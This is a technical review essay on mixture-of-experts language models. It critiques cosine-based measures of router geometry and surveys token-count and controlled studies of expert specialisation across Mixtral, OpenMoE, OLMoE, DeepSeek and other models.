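Researchers train sparse language models from several seeds, often to see how much the loss varies. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) and *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) each report results for small models with five seeds. For mixture-of-experts models trained without repeating data, both papers report a standard deviation in loss of about 0.01 on C4, a standard collection of web text. Models with nearly equal losses could have the same experts in a different order or completely different experts.

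*MoE Pretraining* (2026) offers more direct evidence about routing by comparing training runs with different parallelism layouts, which are ways of dividing the computation among processors. The layout shouldn't matter mathematically, but it changes how numbers are rounded. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the router chooses, and the runs then diverge. The final models were equally good, but most of their routing decisions differed. Changing the layout altered the model about 80% as much as changing the random seed did.

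A claim such as "expert 17 in layer 10 handles dates" may therefore fail even for a second run with the same seed and data. The same roles could still exist under different expert numbers, since experts may have exchanged numbers during training. Many of the differences could also involve experts near the selection cutoff, which tend to have the smallest weights among those that run. *MoE Pretraining* found that using more, smaller experts made routing much less reproducible but did not increase the drift in outputs. This would fit differences concentrated near the cutoff, but it would also fit experts that can largely replace each other.

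To test whether expert roles recur in separately pretrained models, one could run the same text through both models and match experts by the tokens they receive, then check the match on new text and compare it with matches from shuffled data. Comparing router vectors or expert weights directly would be unreliable because the models' hidden states may differ by a rotation. The matching should also allow one expert in the first model to correspond to two in the second, which probably happened between some runs of the vowel experiment. A one-to-one match would leave one of those two experts unmatched.

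## Router vectors in a one-billion-parameter model

Rotating the hidden states preserves the angles between a model's router vectors, but adding the same vector to every router vector changes the angles without affecting the softmax weights or the choice of experts. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) nevertheless uses these angles as evidence that a standard load-balancing loss damages the router. It also makes several claims about how a router vector relates to its expert, some of which are affected by the same shift.

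### Gradients along the same hidden state

Suppose the router sends a token with hidden state h to expert i. The expert's score is sᵢ = rᵢ·h, and a neuron in the expert's first layer computes a = w·h, where w holds the neuron's incoming weights. If L is the training loss, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂rᵢ = (∂L/∂sᵢ) h

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) h

The gradients for the router vector and the neuron's weights are both multiples of the hidden state h, so under plain gradient descent each becomes its starting value plus a weighted sum of hidden states. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling and expect each router vector to end up pointing in a similar direction to its expert's incoming weights.

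Any two linear maps that read h have gradients along h, so the coupling is specific to an expert only if tokens sent elsewhere don't affect its router vector. This holds when the weights are a softmax over the chosen experts alone. *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives the gradient for that case. Let vⱼ be the weight of expert j, and let qⱼ be the rate at which the loss rises as one adds more of expert j's output. Then

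∂L/∂sⱼ = vⱼ (qⱼ − Σ vₑ qₑ)

for the chosen experts, and zero for the rest. Gradient descent raises an expert's score if its output does more to lower the loss than the weighted average of the chosen outputs. OLMoE, one of the models that Ahrac and colleagues test, doesn't rescale the chosen weights. The scores of the other experts then still affect the output, so their router vectors receive gradients from the token after all.

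Two weighted sums of the same hidden states can also point in quite different directions. If an expert receives the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), its router vector might accumulate their sum, (1, 1), while one of its neurons accumulates their difference, (1, −1). These two vectors are at right angles. Ahrac and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a shared history doesn't guarantee alignment, at least for AdamW, the optimiser they used, so whether the directions agree has to be measured.

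### Cosines with and without the balancing loss

Ahrac and colleagues trained two models of about a billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens each. Both had nine mixture-of-experts layers, each with two shared experts and 64 routed experts, six of which ran per token. The models started from the same weights, but one used an auxiliary balancing loss and the other used adjustable biases that affected only the choice of experts. The table gives the average cosine between pairs of router vectors in three layers.

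| Layer | With auxiliary loss | With biases only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The cosines are nearly three times as high with the auxiliary loss as without it, which Ahrac and colleagues call a collapse of router geometry. They argue that when the vectors share a large component, the differences between scores become small relative to that component, so the softmax has less information to distinguish experts.

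The softmax depends on the differences between scores, however large the component they share. For example, the router vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine of −1. Adding (0, 5) to both gives (1, 5) and (−1, 5), which have a cosine of 0.92. The difference between the two scores is still twice the hidden state's first coordinate, so the routing doesn't change.

The average cosine is an especially poor measure here. If we scale all 64 router vectors to length 1 and call their average u, the average cosine between pairs is exactly (64|u|² − 1)/63, so it depends only on the length of u. A cosine of 0.63 corresponds to a length of 0.80, and 0.13 to a length of 0.38. If the router vectors are about equally long, u is approximately a rescaled version of their mean, and adding the same vector to all of them can change that mean to anything.

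The published cosines therefore show that the mean router vector is larger, relative to the differences between experts, in the model with the auxiliary loss. Either the mean grew or the differences shrank, and we can't determine which from the cosines. Smaller differences would matter because they would make the softmax weights more even.

The outputs show little sign of damage. Perplexity on C4 was 20.54 with the auxiliary loss and 20.40 with biases only, a difference in loss of about 0.007. That is smaller than the variation of about 0.01 between seeds for the small models in the previous section, and Ahrac and colleagues report only one run of each kind.

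### Where a shared component can come from

Ahrac and colleagues attribute the higher cosines to the gradients of the balancing loss, which is

N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of assignments that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the expert's average probability in a softmax over all the experts. This loss gives every router vector a gradient along h for every token, whether or not its expert runs. The hidden states have a nonzero average, so Ahrac and colleagues expect all the router vectors to accumulate it.

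The signs of the gradients rule this out under plain gradient descent. A common shift doesn't change the softmax, so it doesn't change the balancing loss, and the loss can't have a slope in that direction. To see this in the formula, let pⱼ be the token's softmax probability for expert j. Treating the fractions fᵢ as constants, as is standard, the token's contribution to the gradient for expert j's score is proportional to

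N pⱼ (fⱼ − Σ fᵢ pᵢ)

and these contributions sum to zero over the experts. Take two experts with 60% and 40% of the assignments, and a token with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The contributions are 0.084 and −0.084. Gradient descent moves the first router vector away from h and the second towards it by the same amount, so their mean stays where it was.

When the layer uses softmax weights, the task loss's gradients with respect to the chosen experts' scores also sum to zero, as the formula in *Router Drift Control* shows. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) uses this fact in a proof about softmax routers. The router vectors in that proof all start at zero, so their sum stays zero throughout gradient training.

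The cosine of 0.63 is more likely to come from growth in the mean than from shrinking differences between the vectors. The mean of 64 random vectors is about an eighth as long as a typical one. If it had stayed that length, the differences would have had to shrink to less than a tenth of their original size to produce such a high cosine. Two things in the training run could have made the mean grow.

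One is the router z-loss. Ahrac and colleagues write that the two models differ only in the balancing rule, but the run with the auxiliary loss also included this second loss, and the other run did not. The z-loss keeps scores small because rounding errors in large scores can distort the softmax. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, repeat an example with one score of 128.5 and ten of 128. Rounding the first down to 128 changes its probability from 0.142 to 0.091. (A common shift is therefore harmless only in exact arithmetic.) The z-loss is

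λ (log Z)², where Z = Σ exp(sⱼ)

and λ is a small constant. Its gradient for expert j's score is 2λ pⱼ log Z, which has the same sign for every expert. Whenever log Z is positive, gradient descent moves all the router vectors away from h.

The z-loss pulls log Z towards zero rather than the average score, as Stollenwerk and colleagues point out for the output layer of a language model. With 64 experts whose scores are all zero, log Z is about 4.16, so the average score must fall to about −4.16 or lower to bring log Z to zero. A router without added constants can do this only if the mean router vector has a negative inner product with the hidden states. The z-loss therefore directly encourages the shared component that the cosines measure, although λ may be too small for training to bring log Z all the way to zero.

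The other possible cause is AdamW, which divides each parameter's averaged gradient by a measure of that parameter's recent gradient sizes. Suppose the gradients for one coordinate of three router vectors are 2, −1 and −1. Plain gradient descent changes the coordinates by amounts proportional to −2, 1 and 1, which leaves their mean fixed. AdamW's first step changes them by amounts proportional to −1, 1 and 1, which moves the mean. Lau and Su (2026) note in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* that centring the gradients beforehand doesn't prevent this kind of drift, because rescaling the rows by different factors brings a shared component back. They therefore centre the final update as well.

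Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, measured the effect in the output layer, where a softmax compares one vector for each token in the vocabulary. They trained models of 125 to 760 million parameters on up to 20 billion tokens. The length of the mean vector was 63% to 82% of the vectors' average length with ordinary Adam, and 1% to 3% with a version that rescales every token's gradient equally. According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), larger learning rates can amplify the drift.

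The effect may be weaker in a router, because load balancing keeps the experts about equally used, whereas some tokens are thousands of times as common as others and so have gradients of very different sizes. But the model trained with biases alone also had cosines of 0.13 to 0.32, while random starting vectors would have cosines of about zero. It had neither a balancing loss nor a z-loss, so AdamW is the obvious explanation if its weights came from a softmax. Ahrac and colleagues list softmax weights in an appendix, but their main formula doesn't specify the function. With sigmoid weights, the task loss could move the mean.

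The balancing loss could still be responsible for the higher cosines through AdamW, which rescales the gradients that the loss adds. In their appendix on AdamW, Ahrac and colleagues say only that rescaling changes the direction of the updates, and don't work out what happens to the mean. They also don't report centred cosines. They trained a third model with biases and a different balancing loss, but no z-loss. Its cosines would help to separate the two explanations, but they don't report them.

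### Scores, activations and the router direction

To test the coupling itself, Ahrac and colleagues ran the titles of 1,000 Wikipedia articles through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. For the last token of each title, they recorded each chosen expert's router score and how strongly its two input projections responded, measured by the length of each projection's output vector. Higher scores went with stronger responses in all three models.

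This correlation depends on the common shift. Adding c to every router vector adds c·h to every score, and c·h varies from token to token. A large enough c could swamp the original variation in the scores without affecting which experts run. The response of the second projection (the "up" projection) has a further problem, since one can rescale its neurons without changing the expert's function, which isn't possible for the first (the "gate" projection, which is separate from the router).

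Ahrac and colleagues give a better comparison in an appendix. For each token, they measured the responses of all the experts and compared those the router had chosen with those it had not. A common shift doesn't affect this comparison because it doesn't change which experts are chosen. The table gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

| Model | Gate projection | Layers with a positive difference | Up projection | Layers with a positive difference |
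|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.471 | 16 of 16 | 0.292 | 16 of 16 |
| Qwen | 0.166 | 48 of 48 | −0.014 | 13 of 48 |
| DeepSeek | 0.008 | 22 of 40 | 0.281 | 39 of 40 |

Only the gate column is also unaffected by rescaling neurons. By that measure, chosen experts respond more strongly than the others in OLMoE, slightly more strongly in Qwen, and about equally in DeepSeek. The coupling seems real in some models, but the positive correlations in all three make it look more general than it is.

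In their own model with biases only, Ahrac and colleagues also paired each router vector with a random expert from the same layer. After the start of training, the correlation between scores and activations was higher for the true pairs than for the random ones. A shared component can't easily explain this difference, because it adds the same amount to every expert's score for a given token. The comparison is therefore more convincing than the correlation alone.

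In another experiment on OLMoE, working on one layer at a time, Ahrac and colleagues let the router choose experts as usual, then deleted the component along each chosen expert's router vector from that expert's input. For comparison, they deleted components along 32 other directions, derived from the same expert's weights and made perpendicular to the router vector. In 15 of 16 layers, deleting the router-vector component raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median comparison did. In layer 13, it lowered the loss slightly.

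The model's behaviour determines the effect of deleting a given direction, but not which direction to choose. In the earlier example, deleting the component along (1, 0) removes the first coordinate, which decides the routing. After the common shift, deleting the component along (1, 5) removes mostly the second coordinate, which doesn't affect the routing. OLMoE's training included both the balancing loss and the z-loss, so its router vectors may well have a large shared component. Deleting that component could hurt any expert, for example by removing much of what all the hidden states have in common. The comparison directions would contain little of the shared component because they are perpendicular to the router vector.

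The router direction was also the most important of the 33 directions in only one layer, though it ranked in the top five in 14 layers. Repeating the experiment with centred router vectors would show whether the effect is specific to the individual expert. Deleting another expert's centred vector would be a useful additional comparison.

### A router made of averages

If router vectors mainly summarise the hidden states sent to their experts, averages of those states should be able to replace them. Ahrac and colleagues built such a router using a running version of k-means, the clustering algorithm also used to relabel the marijuana draws. Each expert has a centroid, which is a moving average of the hidden states it has received. At every update, the centroid becomes 99% of its old value plus 1% of the average of the newly assigned hidden states. The router computes the cosine between each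 centroid and the token's hidden state, adds a balancing bias, and picks the six experts with the highest totals. None of the router's parameters are trained by gradient descent.

| Router | Training perplexity | C4 perplexity | Excess load on the busiest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, auxiliary loss and z-loss | 15.09 | 20.54 | 53% |
| Learned, biases only | 15.01 | 20.40 | 8% |
| K-means | 15.40 | 21.01 | 4% |

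The k-means router has about 3% higher perplexity than the learned router with biases, but it spreads the tokens most evenly. These results pass the invariance test because perplexity and load depend only on what the model does. The centroids are also much less arbitrary than learned router vectors, because the hidden states determine them and adding the same vector to every centroid would change the cosines and therefore the routing.

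The experiment shows that averages are enough for good performance, but this doesn't establish Ahrac and colleagues' conclusion that averaging captures a substantial part of what a learned router learns. The experts trained alongside the k-means router and could adapt to whatever division of tokens it produced. A model with a fixed random router would show how much of the performance comes from that adaptation, but the paper doesn't include one.

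On 6.9 million held-out tokens, the k-means model's loss was 0.061 higher than the learned router's when the token to be predicted was among the rarest 10%, and about the same when it was very common. The gap was also 2.7 times as large for tokens whose sixth and seventh highest scores were closest together as for tokens where those two scores were furthest apart. Learned routers may therefore place the boundaries between experts more usefully than averages can.

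### Centring before comparing

Other researchers have used raw cosines as a direct measure of specialisation. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) describes a method that varies the number of active experts during training, and tests it on a 20-billion-parameter model with 96 experts per layer. In nearly every layer, the average absolute cosine between router vectors was lower with this method than with a fixed number of active experts. The paper presents this as strong quantitative evidence of more specialised experts, but a smaller shared component would produce the same result without any change in routing.

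Even a sound measure of router vectors would show only how routing specialises, not what the experts compute. Liu (2026), in *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, compared experts directly by measuring how each one's output responds to small changes in its input. In Mistral's 8×7B model, the average cosine between the experts' responses was between 0.03 and 0.09. Ahrac and colleagues say this model was trained with the same kind of auxiliary losses as their own, so those losses evidently don't make experts compute the same function.

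Subtracting the mean router vector removes the common shift, and Tran and colleagues did this when matching experts. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, did the same for four models, including OLMoE, and found that it did not change any choice of experts or the language-modelling loss. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, centre router vectors before using them to estimate which inputs each expert prefers.

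However, centring makes the plain average cosine useless. Centred vectors sum to zero, so if 64 of them have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs is always −1/63, no matter how the router divides the tokens. The average absolute cosine is still informative. For random vectors in the 1,024 dimensions of the model trained by Ahrac and colleagues, it would be about 0.03 after centring.

The angles can still depend on how the model stores its parameters. Many models multiply each coordinate of the normalised hidden state by a learned factor before passing it to the router and experts. Halving one factor and doubling the corresponding weights in the router and experts leaves the output the same but changes the angles between router vectors. Multiplying the factors into the router vectors before centring them removes this ambiguity.

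Comparing scores instead of vectors may be simpler. One would run ordinary text through the model, subtract the average score for each token, and calculate how strongly the scores of different experts correlate across tokens. A common shift or a change in the coordinate factors would not affect the result.

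## Token counts in Mixtral, OpenMoE, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3

Another way to study experts, without using the router vectors, is to run text through a model and count which tokens each expert receives. Renumbering the experts changes only the labels on these counts, and common shifts, rotations of the hidden states and reordering of neurons leave the counts unchanged. Identical experts are an exception, but a trained model is unlikely to contain exact copies.

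Token counts therefore pass the invariance test, unlike raw router angles. The reports that used the counts still disagreed about whether experts specialise by topic or by word, partly because they examined different layers and used different baselines.

### Parts of speech and topics

*ST-MoE* (2022) describes a model with an encoder, which reads a text with gaps in it, and a decoder, which writes the missing words. Each had six sparse layers of 32 experts. The researchers ran a batch of text through the model and read the tokens that each expert received. Some encoder experts received mostly punctuation, and others mostly verbs, proper names or numbers. The paper says that these examples came from a larger set in which most experts had no clear pattern, so they show that such experts exist but not that they are typical.

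For one kind of token, the marker that stands for a gap, the report also gives the entropy of the distribution over experts. The entropy is 0 if all the markers go to one expert and about 3.5 if they spread evenly over 32. It was between 1.2 and 2.2 in the encoder's layers and 3.4 in every decoder layer, which corresponds to an even spread over about 3 to 9 experts in the encoder and about 30 in the decoder.

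*ST-MoE* suggests that the decoder's experts don't specialise because gap markers make up more of its text and because load balancing applied to smaller groups of tokens there. Balancing does force the markers to spread across some experts. In the report's example of decoder text, two of the five tokens are markers. At that rate, the markers would fill about 13 evenly loaded experts. But they spread over the equivalent of 30, so balancing doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

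In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that specialise by topic. Mixtral 8×7B has 32 layers, each with eight experts, and each layer runs two of its experts per token. The researchers used text from the Pile, a large collection divided by source, and measured the proportion of each source's tokens that went to each expert in the first, middle and last layers. The proportions were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems.

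*Mixtral of Experts* found signs of routing by syntax. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and indentation always did, particularly in the first and last layers. The paper also measured how often consecutive tokens shared an expert. The table gives the range of these percentages across eight sources.

| | By chance | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
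| Same first choice | 12.5 | 13.6–14.9 | 23.6–28.4 | 19.7–26.3 |
| At least one of the two experts in common | 46 | 44.9–49.9 | 61.6–67.0 | 44.5–53.6 |

The chance figures assume that all experts are equally popular. If two of the eight experts were each the first choice for 20% of tokens and the other six for 10% each, the same first choice would recur 14% of the time, which is enough to explain the first layer. Unequal popularity could explain the middle layer only if the router used fewer than four experts for most tokens, but later measurements found that Mixtral's experts received nearly equal shares of tokens.

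Neighbouring tokens share experts more often than chance in the middle layer, which is evidence against routing by word alone. In the first layer, where the hidden state mostly reflects the token itself, they share experts about as often as expected by chance. Something that neighbours have in common must therefore affect routing in higher layers. It could be the phrase, or a subject much narrower than "biology". Averaging over a whole source would hide either effect.

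### The same word in different contexts

In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made the strongest case for routing by word. Their 8-billion-parameter model had 32 experts in every sixth layer and ran two of them per token, along with a shared expert. They counted tokens by source, programming language, natural language, task, position in the text and token identity. The published plots come from the third of the model's four sparse layers, because they saw no significant differences between layers.

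Experts differed only slightly in the sources of the tokens they received. Expert 21 received somewhat more code than average, and expert 10 somewhat more text from books. Assembly, BlitzMax, Java and Python were routed in much the same way. Natural languages differed more, with simplified and traditional Chinese both going disproportionately to experts 5 and 16. Experts specialised most clearly by token. The word piece "ed", for instance, went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". Xue and colleagues called this context-independent specialisation.

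Related words also went to the same experts. "Have", "has" and "had" were among the top tokens for expert 30, and "can", "will" and "would" were among those for expert 31. The top tokens for expert 21 included the equals sign, "and" and the line break, which are common in code and mathematics, so its specialisation in code could come from these tokens.

Suppose, for example, that an expert receives 80% of line breaks and 10% of all other tokens, whatever the text is about. If line breaks make up 15% of the tokens in code and 3% in prose, the expert will receive about 20% of code tokens and 12% of prose tokens. A test for a preference for code itself would have to compare the share of line breaks the expert receives in code with the share it receives in prose.

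Xue and colleagues also found routing by token in DeepSeekMoE, but not in Mixtral. They suggested that Mixtral's developers had made its experts from copies of an existing dense model, Mistral 7B, though the only evidence they cite for this is a social media post. Experts that start as copies may be less likely to divide the vocabulary between them.

OpenMoE concludes that routing settles early in training, because the experts chosen for tokens such as "ed" hardly changed between checkpoints, even after the share of code was cut and the training objective changed. The paper suggests that routing may settle during the warm-up phase, but its checkpoints were 200 billion tokens apart, so they show only that it had settled within roughly the first fifth of training.

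### Domains and vocabulary in OLMoE

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, found both topics and words. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and runs eight for each token. They defined two statistics:

domain specialisation = tokens from the domain sent to the expert / all tokens from the domain

vocabulary specialisation = occurrences of the token sent to the expert / all occurrences of the token

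OLMoE sends each token to 8 of 64 experts, so if routing ignored the domain and used all experts equally, each expert would receive 12.5% of each domain's tokens. Many experts received far more or far less than this from specialised sources such as arXiv and GitHub, and one expert in the first layer received nearly every arXiv token. General web text was spread about evenly across the experts. In Mixtral, where the same calculation gives 25%, the experts showed little specialisation by domain in any layer, in agreement with Jiang and colleagues.

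For vocabulary, OLMoE usually counts only each token's top-scoring expert, which makes the chance level 1/64, or 1.6%. In the layer numbered 7, one expert was the top choice for 98% of occurrences of "Jesus" and 90% of "God". Another was the top choice for many words for family members. These examples are the highest percentages among many tokens, and some may rest on as few as ten occurrences. A token that goes to an expert 80% of the time has an 11% chance of going there all ten times. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern, which is too strong to be chance.

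Vocabulary specialisation was greater in later layers, where the choice of expert depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just read. Good predictions depend on context, so this is evidence against context-independent routing as a general description, though the description might still fit the early layers.

Muennighoff and colleagues had checkpoints from much earlier in training than Xue and colleagues did. After about 1% of training, up to 60% of the experts chosen for a token matched those chosen at the end, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. After 40% of training, up to 80% matched. Routing therefore takes shape early, but at least a fifth of the choices still changed in the last 60% of training.

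### How much code makes a code expert

Domain specialisation is the proportion of a domain's tokens that go to an expert. The name "code expert" suggests instead that most of the expert's tokens are code. The two proportions can be very different if the domain is a small part of the text.

Of the 4,060 billion tokens in OLMoE's training collection, 101 billion are in its dedicated code set, or about 2.5%. (Web pages contain some code too, which this ignores.) With perfect load balancing, each expert processes 12.5% of all tokens. If r is the proportion of code tokens that go to a particular expert, code makes up this proportion of what it receives:

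r × 2.5% / 12.5%

The table gives the result for four values of r. The last column shows what the same expert would receive if a researcher tested it on equal amounts of code and other text.

| Code tokens sent to the expert | Code as a share of its tokens, training mix | Code as a share of its tokens, half-code test set |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 25% | 5% | 67% |
| 50% | 10% | 81% |
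| 100% | 20% | 91% |

Even if an expert with an average load received every code token in the training mix, four-fifths of its tokens would be other text. On the half-code test set, almost all of the same expert's tokens would be code. Code could make up most of its tokens in the training mix only if it received less than 40% as many tokens as the average expert.

A smaller share can still establish a preference. If an expert has no preference and its tokens are independent, code will usually make up about 2.2% to 2.8% of a sample of 10,000 tokens. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers, so a few would fall outside that range by chance. If none of them had a preference, there would be only a 5% chance that any exceeded a threshold of about 3.1%. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so a realistic threshold would be higher.

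An expert at 5% would therefore clearly receive more than its share of code, but calling it a code expert would be misleading when only 5% of its tokens are code. It would be accurate to say that it receives a quarter of all code tokens, twice the average. The expert that received nearly every arXiv token is a more extreme case, because arXiv papers are only 0.5% of the training collection. If that expert processed about as many tokens as the others, roughly 4% of its tokens came from arXiv.

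The baseline varies a lot between models. Code made up 52% of OpenMoE's early training mix, so an expert with no preference would have received mostly code. The number of experts in a layer and the number it runs also limit the share of an expert's tokens that can come from one domain. In a layer that runs 8 of 256 experts, a domain that makes up 2.5% of the text could supply up to 80% of the tokens for an expert with an average load. In Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8, it could supply at most 10%.

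### Balancing within one text

Load balancing during training can also prevent experts from specialising by topic. If it worked perfectly within every sequence (a separate stretch of training text), a sequence of Python code would use all the experts equally, and so would a sequence of poetry, so no expert could specialise in either. Experts could still specialise in punctuation or verbs, because most sequences contain both.

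This may be why the multilingual version of the *ST-MoE* model had experts for numbers and conjunctions but none for particular languages. Its balancing loss applied to groups that usually held two to four sequences, each in one language. Balancing over all groups together usually gave worse balance and performance, and *ST-MoE* doesn't report whether this produced language experts.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a more direct test. DeepSeek compared two models of 16 billion parameters. One used a loss that balanced the experts within each sequence. The other used adjustable biases, which balanced them only over a whole batch of sequences. For three domains from the Pile, the researchers calculated each expert's relative load, which is its number of tokens divided by the number it would receive under perfect balance. (In OLMoE, a domain specialisation of 12.5% would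 be a relative load of 1, and 100% would be a relative load of 8.)

Loads differed more between domains in the model with biases, and the report says that this tended to hold across all layers. The evidence is a set of plots with no summary statistic. The plots cover only these two smaller models, so they don't show how strongly experts specialise by domain in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Comparing domains can also miss experts that receive many tokens in every domain.

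DeepSeek then trained models with a loss that balanced experts over the batch, to separate the scope of balancing from the use of biases.

| Balancing method | Validation loss, 1B model | Validation loss, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss within each sequence | 2.258 | 2.085 |
| Biases over the batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |
| Loss over the batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |

The two batch-level methods had the same loss, so the scope of balancing seems to matter more than the mechanism. The improvement of 0.005 is smaller than the variation of about 0.01 between seeds in the small models described earlier, but it appeared at both sizes, which makes luck less likely. DeepSeek attributes the improvement to experts being freer to specialise by domain, but the report doesn't measure specialisation in the models trained with the batch-level loss.

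When a router assigns whole sequences instead of single tokens, experts cannot specialise by word. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) found that sequence-level routing could produce weak specialisation by topic.

### Changing the sense of a word

The effects of word and meaning are hard to separate in ordinary text, because texts on different topics use different words. In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) therefore used pairs of sentences meant to differ in either word or meaning, but not both. They tested six models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families.

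The first test used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, as with "carry" in carrying camping gear and sound that carries over water. If routing depended only on the word, its sense would not affect which experts the router chose.

The measure was the number of experts the two sentences had in common, corrected for chance. If a layer runs k of N experts and o of them are in common, the score is

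(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Random choices score 0 on average, and identical choices score 1. DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256 routed experts, so two random choices would share 0.25 experts on average. If two choices shared six experts, the score would be (6 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.74.

In all six models, overlap was higher when the word kept its sense, with p-values below 0.001. But overlap was far above chance whether or not the sense changed, and the average differences were only a few hundredths. A difference of 0.06 in DeepSeek-R1 would amount to about half an expert out of eight. The word itself therefore seems to have a large effect on routing, and its sense a smaller one.

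Sentences that use a word in the same sense may also be on similar topics, which could account for some of the difference. The second test avoided this by keeping the sentence and changing the word. In "My last show was glorious", for example, "splendid" preserves the meaning better than "notable" does. The closer substitute again led to more overlap in every model. But the closer word might also resemble the original more in other ways, such as how often people use it. Similarity in meaning is the simplest explanation for both results.

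The effect was generally largest in the middle layers, which may be why Jiang and colleagues saw the clearest syntactic patterns in the first and last layers. Averaging over all layers could therefore make routing look more dependent on words than it is in the middle layers.

The experiment may overstate the effect of meaning in ordinary text. Each prompt was a request to define the word in its context, followed by the start of an answer that stopped just before the definition. The model would be expected to represent the word's sense at that point, because the first word of the definition would often depend on it. Olson and colleagues also suggest that the effect grows with model size, but six models that differ in design and training are too few to establish that.

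### Parallel texts

Translations keep the meaning roughly constant while changing nearly all the words. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran the same passages in English and 12 other languages through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and GPT-OSS-20B. Because a translation's tokens don't match the original's one to one, they averaged the router's softmax weights over each passage and compared the averages. Their measure, a form of Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two passages use the experts in the same proportions. It also adjusts for routers' tendency to concentrate on fewer experts in later layers.

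Divergence from English was high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle, most clearly in Qwen3. Phi-3.5-MoE showed this U-shape only after its first two layers. OLMoE, whose training text was mostly English, showed it for French and Chinese but not for most of the other languages. The U-shape may be because the early layers respond to the words of the input and the late layers to the words of the output, while the middle layers respond more to what the passage is about.

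Topic had the opposite pattern to language, though a weaker one. When Bandarkar and colleagues compared English mathematical and medical text with general English text, the routing differed most in the middle layers. A researcher who looked only at the first layer could therefore find experts for particular languages and none for medicine, while one who looked only at the middle layers of the same model might find the reverse.

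In the middle layers, routing was also closer to that of English for languages the model understood better, as measured by reading comprehension on the same passages. The correlation between divergence from English routing and comprehension accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers and between −0.40 and −0.60 in GPT-OSS. More training text in a language could both improve comprehension and bring its routing closer to that of English, so the correlation doesn't show that shared experts cause better comprehension.

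### What experts do with their tokens

The researchers chose all these categories. The same expert can receive more code, more line breaks and more end-of-line tokens than average, and the counts alone don't determine which description is best. Controlled pairs can rule out only the descriptions that someone has thought to test.

Token counts also show only routing specialisation, so they don't establish whether experts contain similar knowledge. Muennighoff and colleagues take OLMoE's domain specialisation as a sign that its experts contain little redundant knowledge, but experts that receive different inputs can do nearly the same job, as two did in the vowel experiment. Muennighoff and colleagues also take Mixtral's even routing as a sign that its experts may contain similar knowledge, but Liu's measurements showed that those experts respond quite differently to small changes in their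 input.

Muennighoff and colleagues also found that few pairs of experts in a layer often run together, and suggest that this too may indicate little redundancy. But two experts could compute the same function and never run together, if the router always chose only one of them for each token.

Hash layers are the clearest example of routing specialisation without a meaningful division of labour. They use a fixed random rule to assign each token in the vocabulary to an expert. Every token has a vocabulary specialisation of 100%, yet the tokens assigned to each expert have nothing in common. According to *ST-MoE*, such models performed competitively with models that learned their routing. The experts can presumably adapt to the tokens they receive, so they may still develop different functions, but the token counts would have been the same before training.

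Changing the routing gives better evidence about function than counting tokens. Bandarkar and colleagues identified experts that ran more often on English mathematical or medical text than on general text. They then made the router favour those experts in the middle layers while the model answered mathematical or medical questions in other languages. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2% across three models and more than 15 languages. Favouring experts in other layers, or experts associated with particular languages, only reduced accuracy. This suggests that some experts that receive mathematical text also help with mathematics. However, the intervention changed the use of several experts at once, so it doesn't show what any one of them contributes.

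## Hidden states and routing in five pretrained models

A router's only input is the hidden state, so any pattern in the token counts must come from the hidden states and the router vectors. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues argued that expert specialisation is therefore a by-product of how a model arranges its hidden states, and that people mostly can't interpret the resulting patterns.

### Similar states get similar scores

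Let R be the matrix whose rows are the router vectors, so that Rh lists every expert's score for the hidden state h. If two hidden states differ by d, their scores differ by Rd. Wang and colleagues split d into d₁, which lies in the main directions along which the hidden states vary, and d₂, which is perpendicular to those directions. Their Proposition 1 states that

|Rd| ≤ A |d₁| + |Rd₂|

where the bars denote length and A is the largest factor by which R can stretch a vector in the main directions. The proof is short. Since R is linear, Rd is the sum of Rd₁ and Rd₂, and a sum is never longer than its parts laid end to end. By the definition of A, the length of Rd₁ is at most A|d₁|.

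In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 1,200 directions capture nearly all the variation, so d₂ is close to zero and similar hidden states must get similar scores. The differences between scores in this model are far smaller than the bound allows, although Wang and colleagues call the bound tight.

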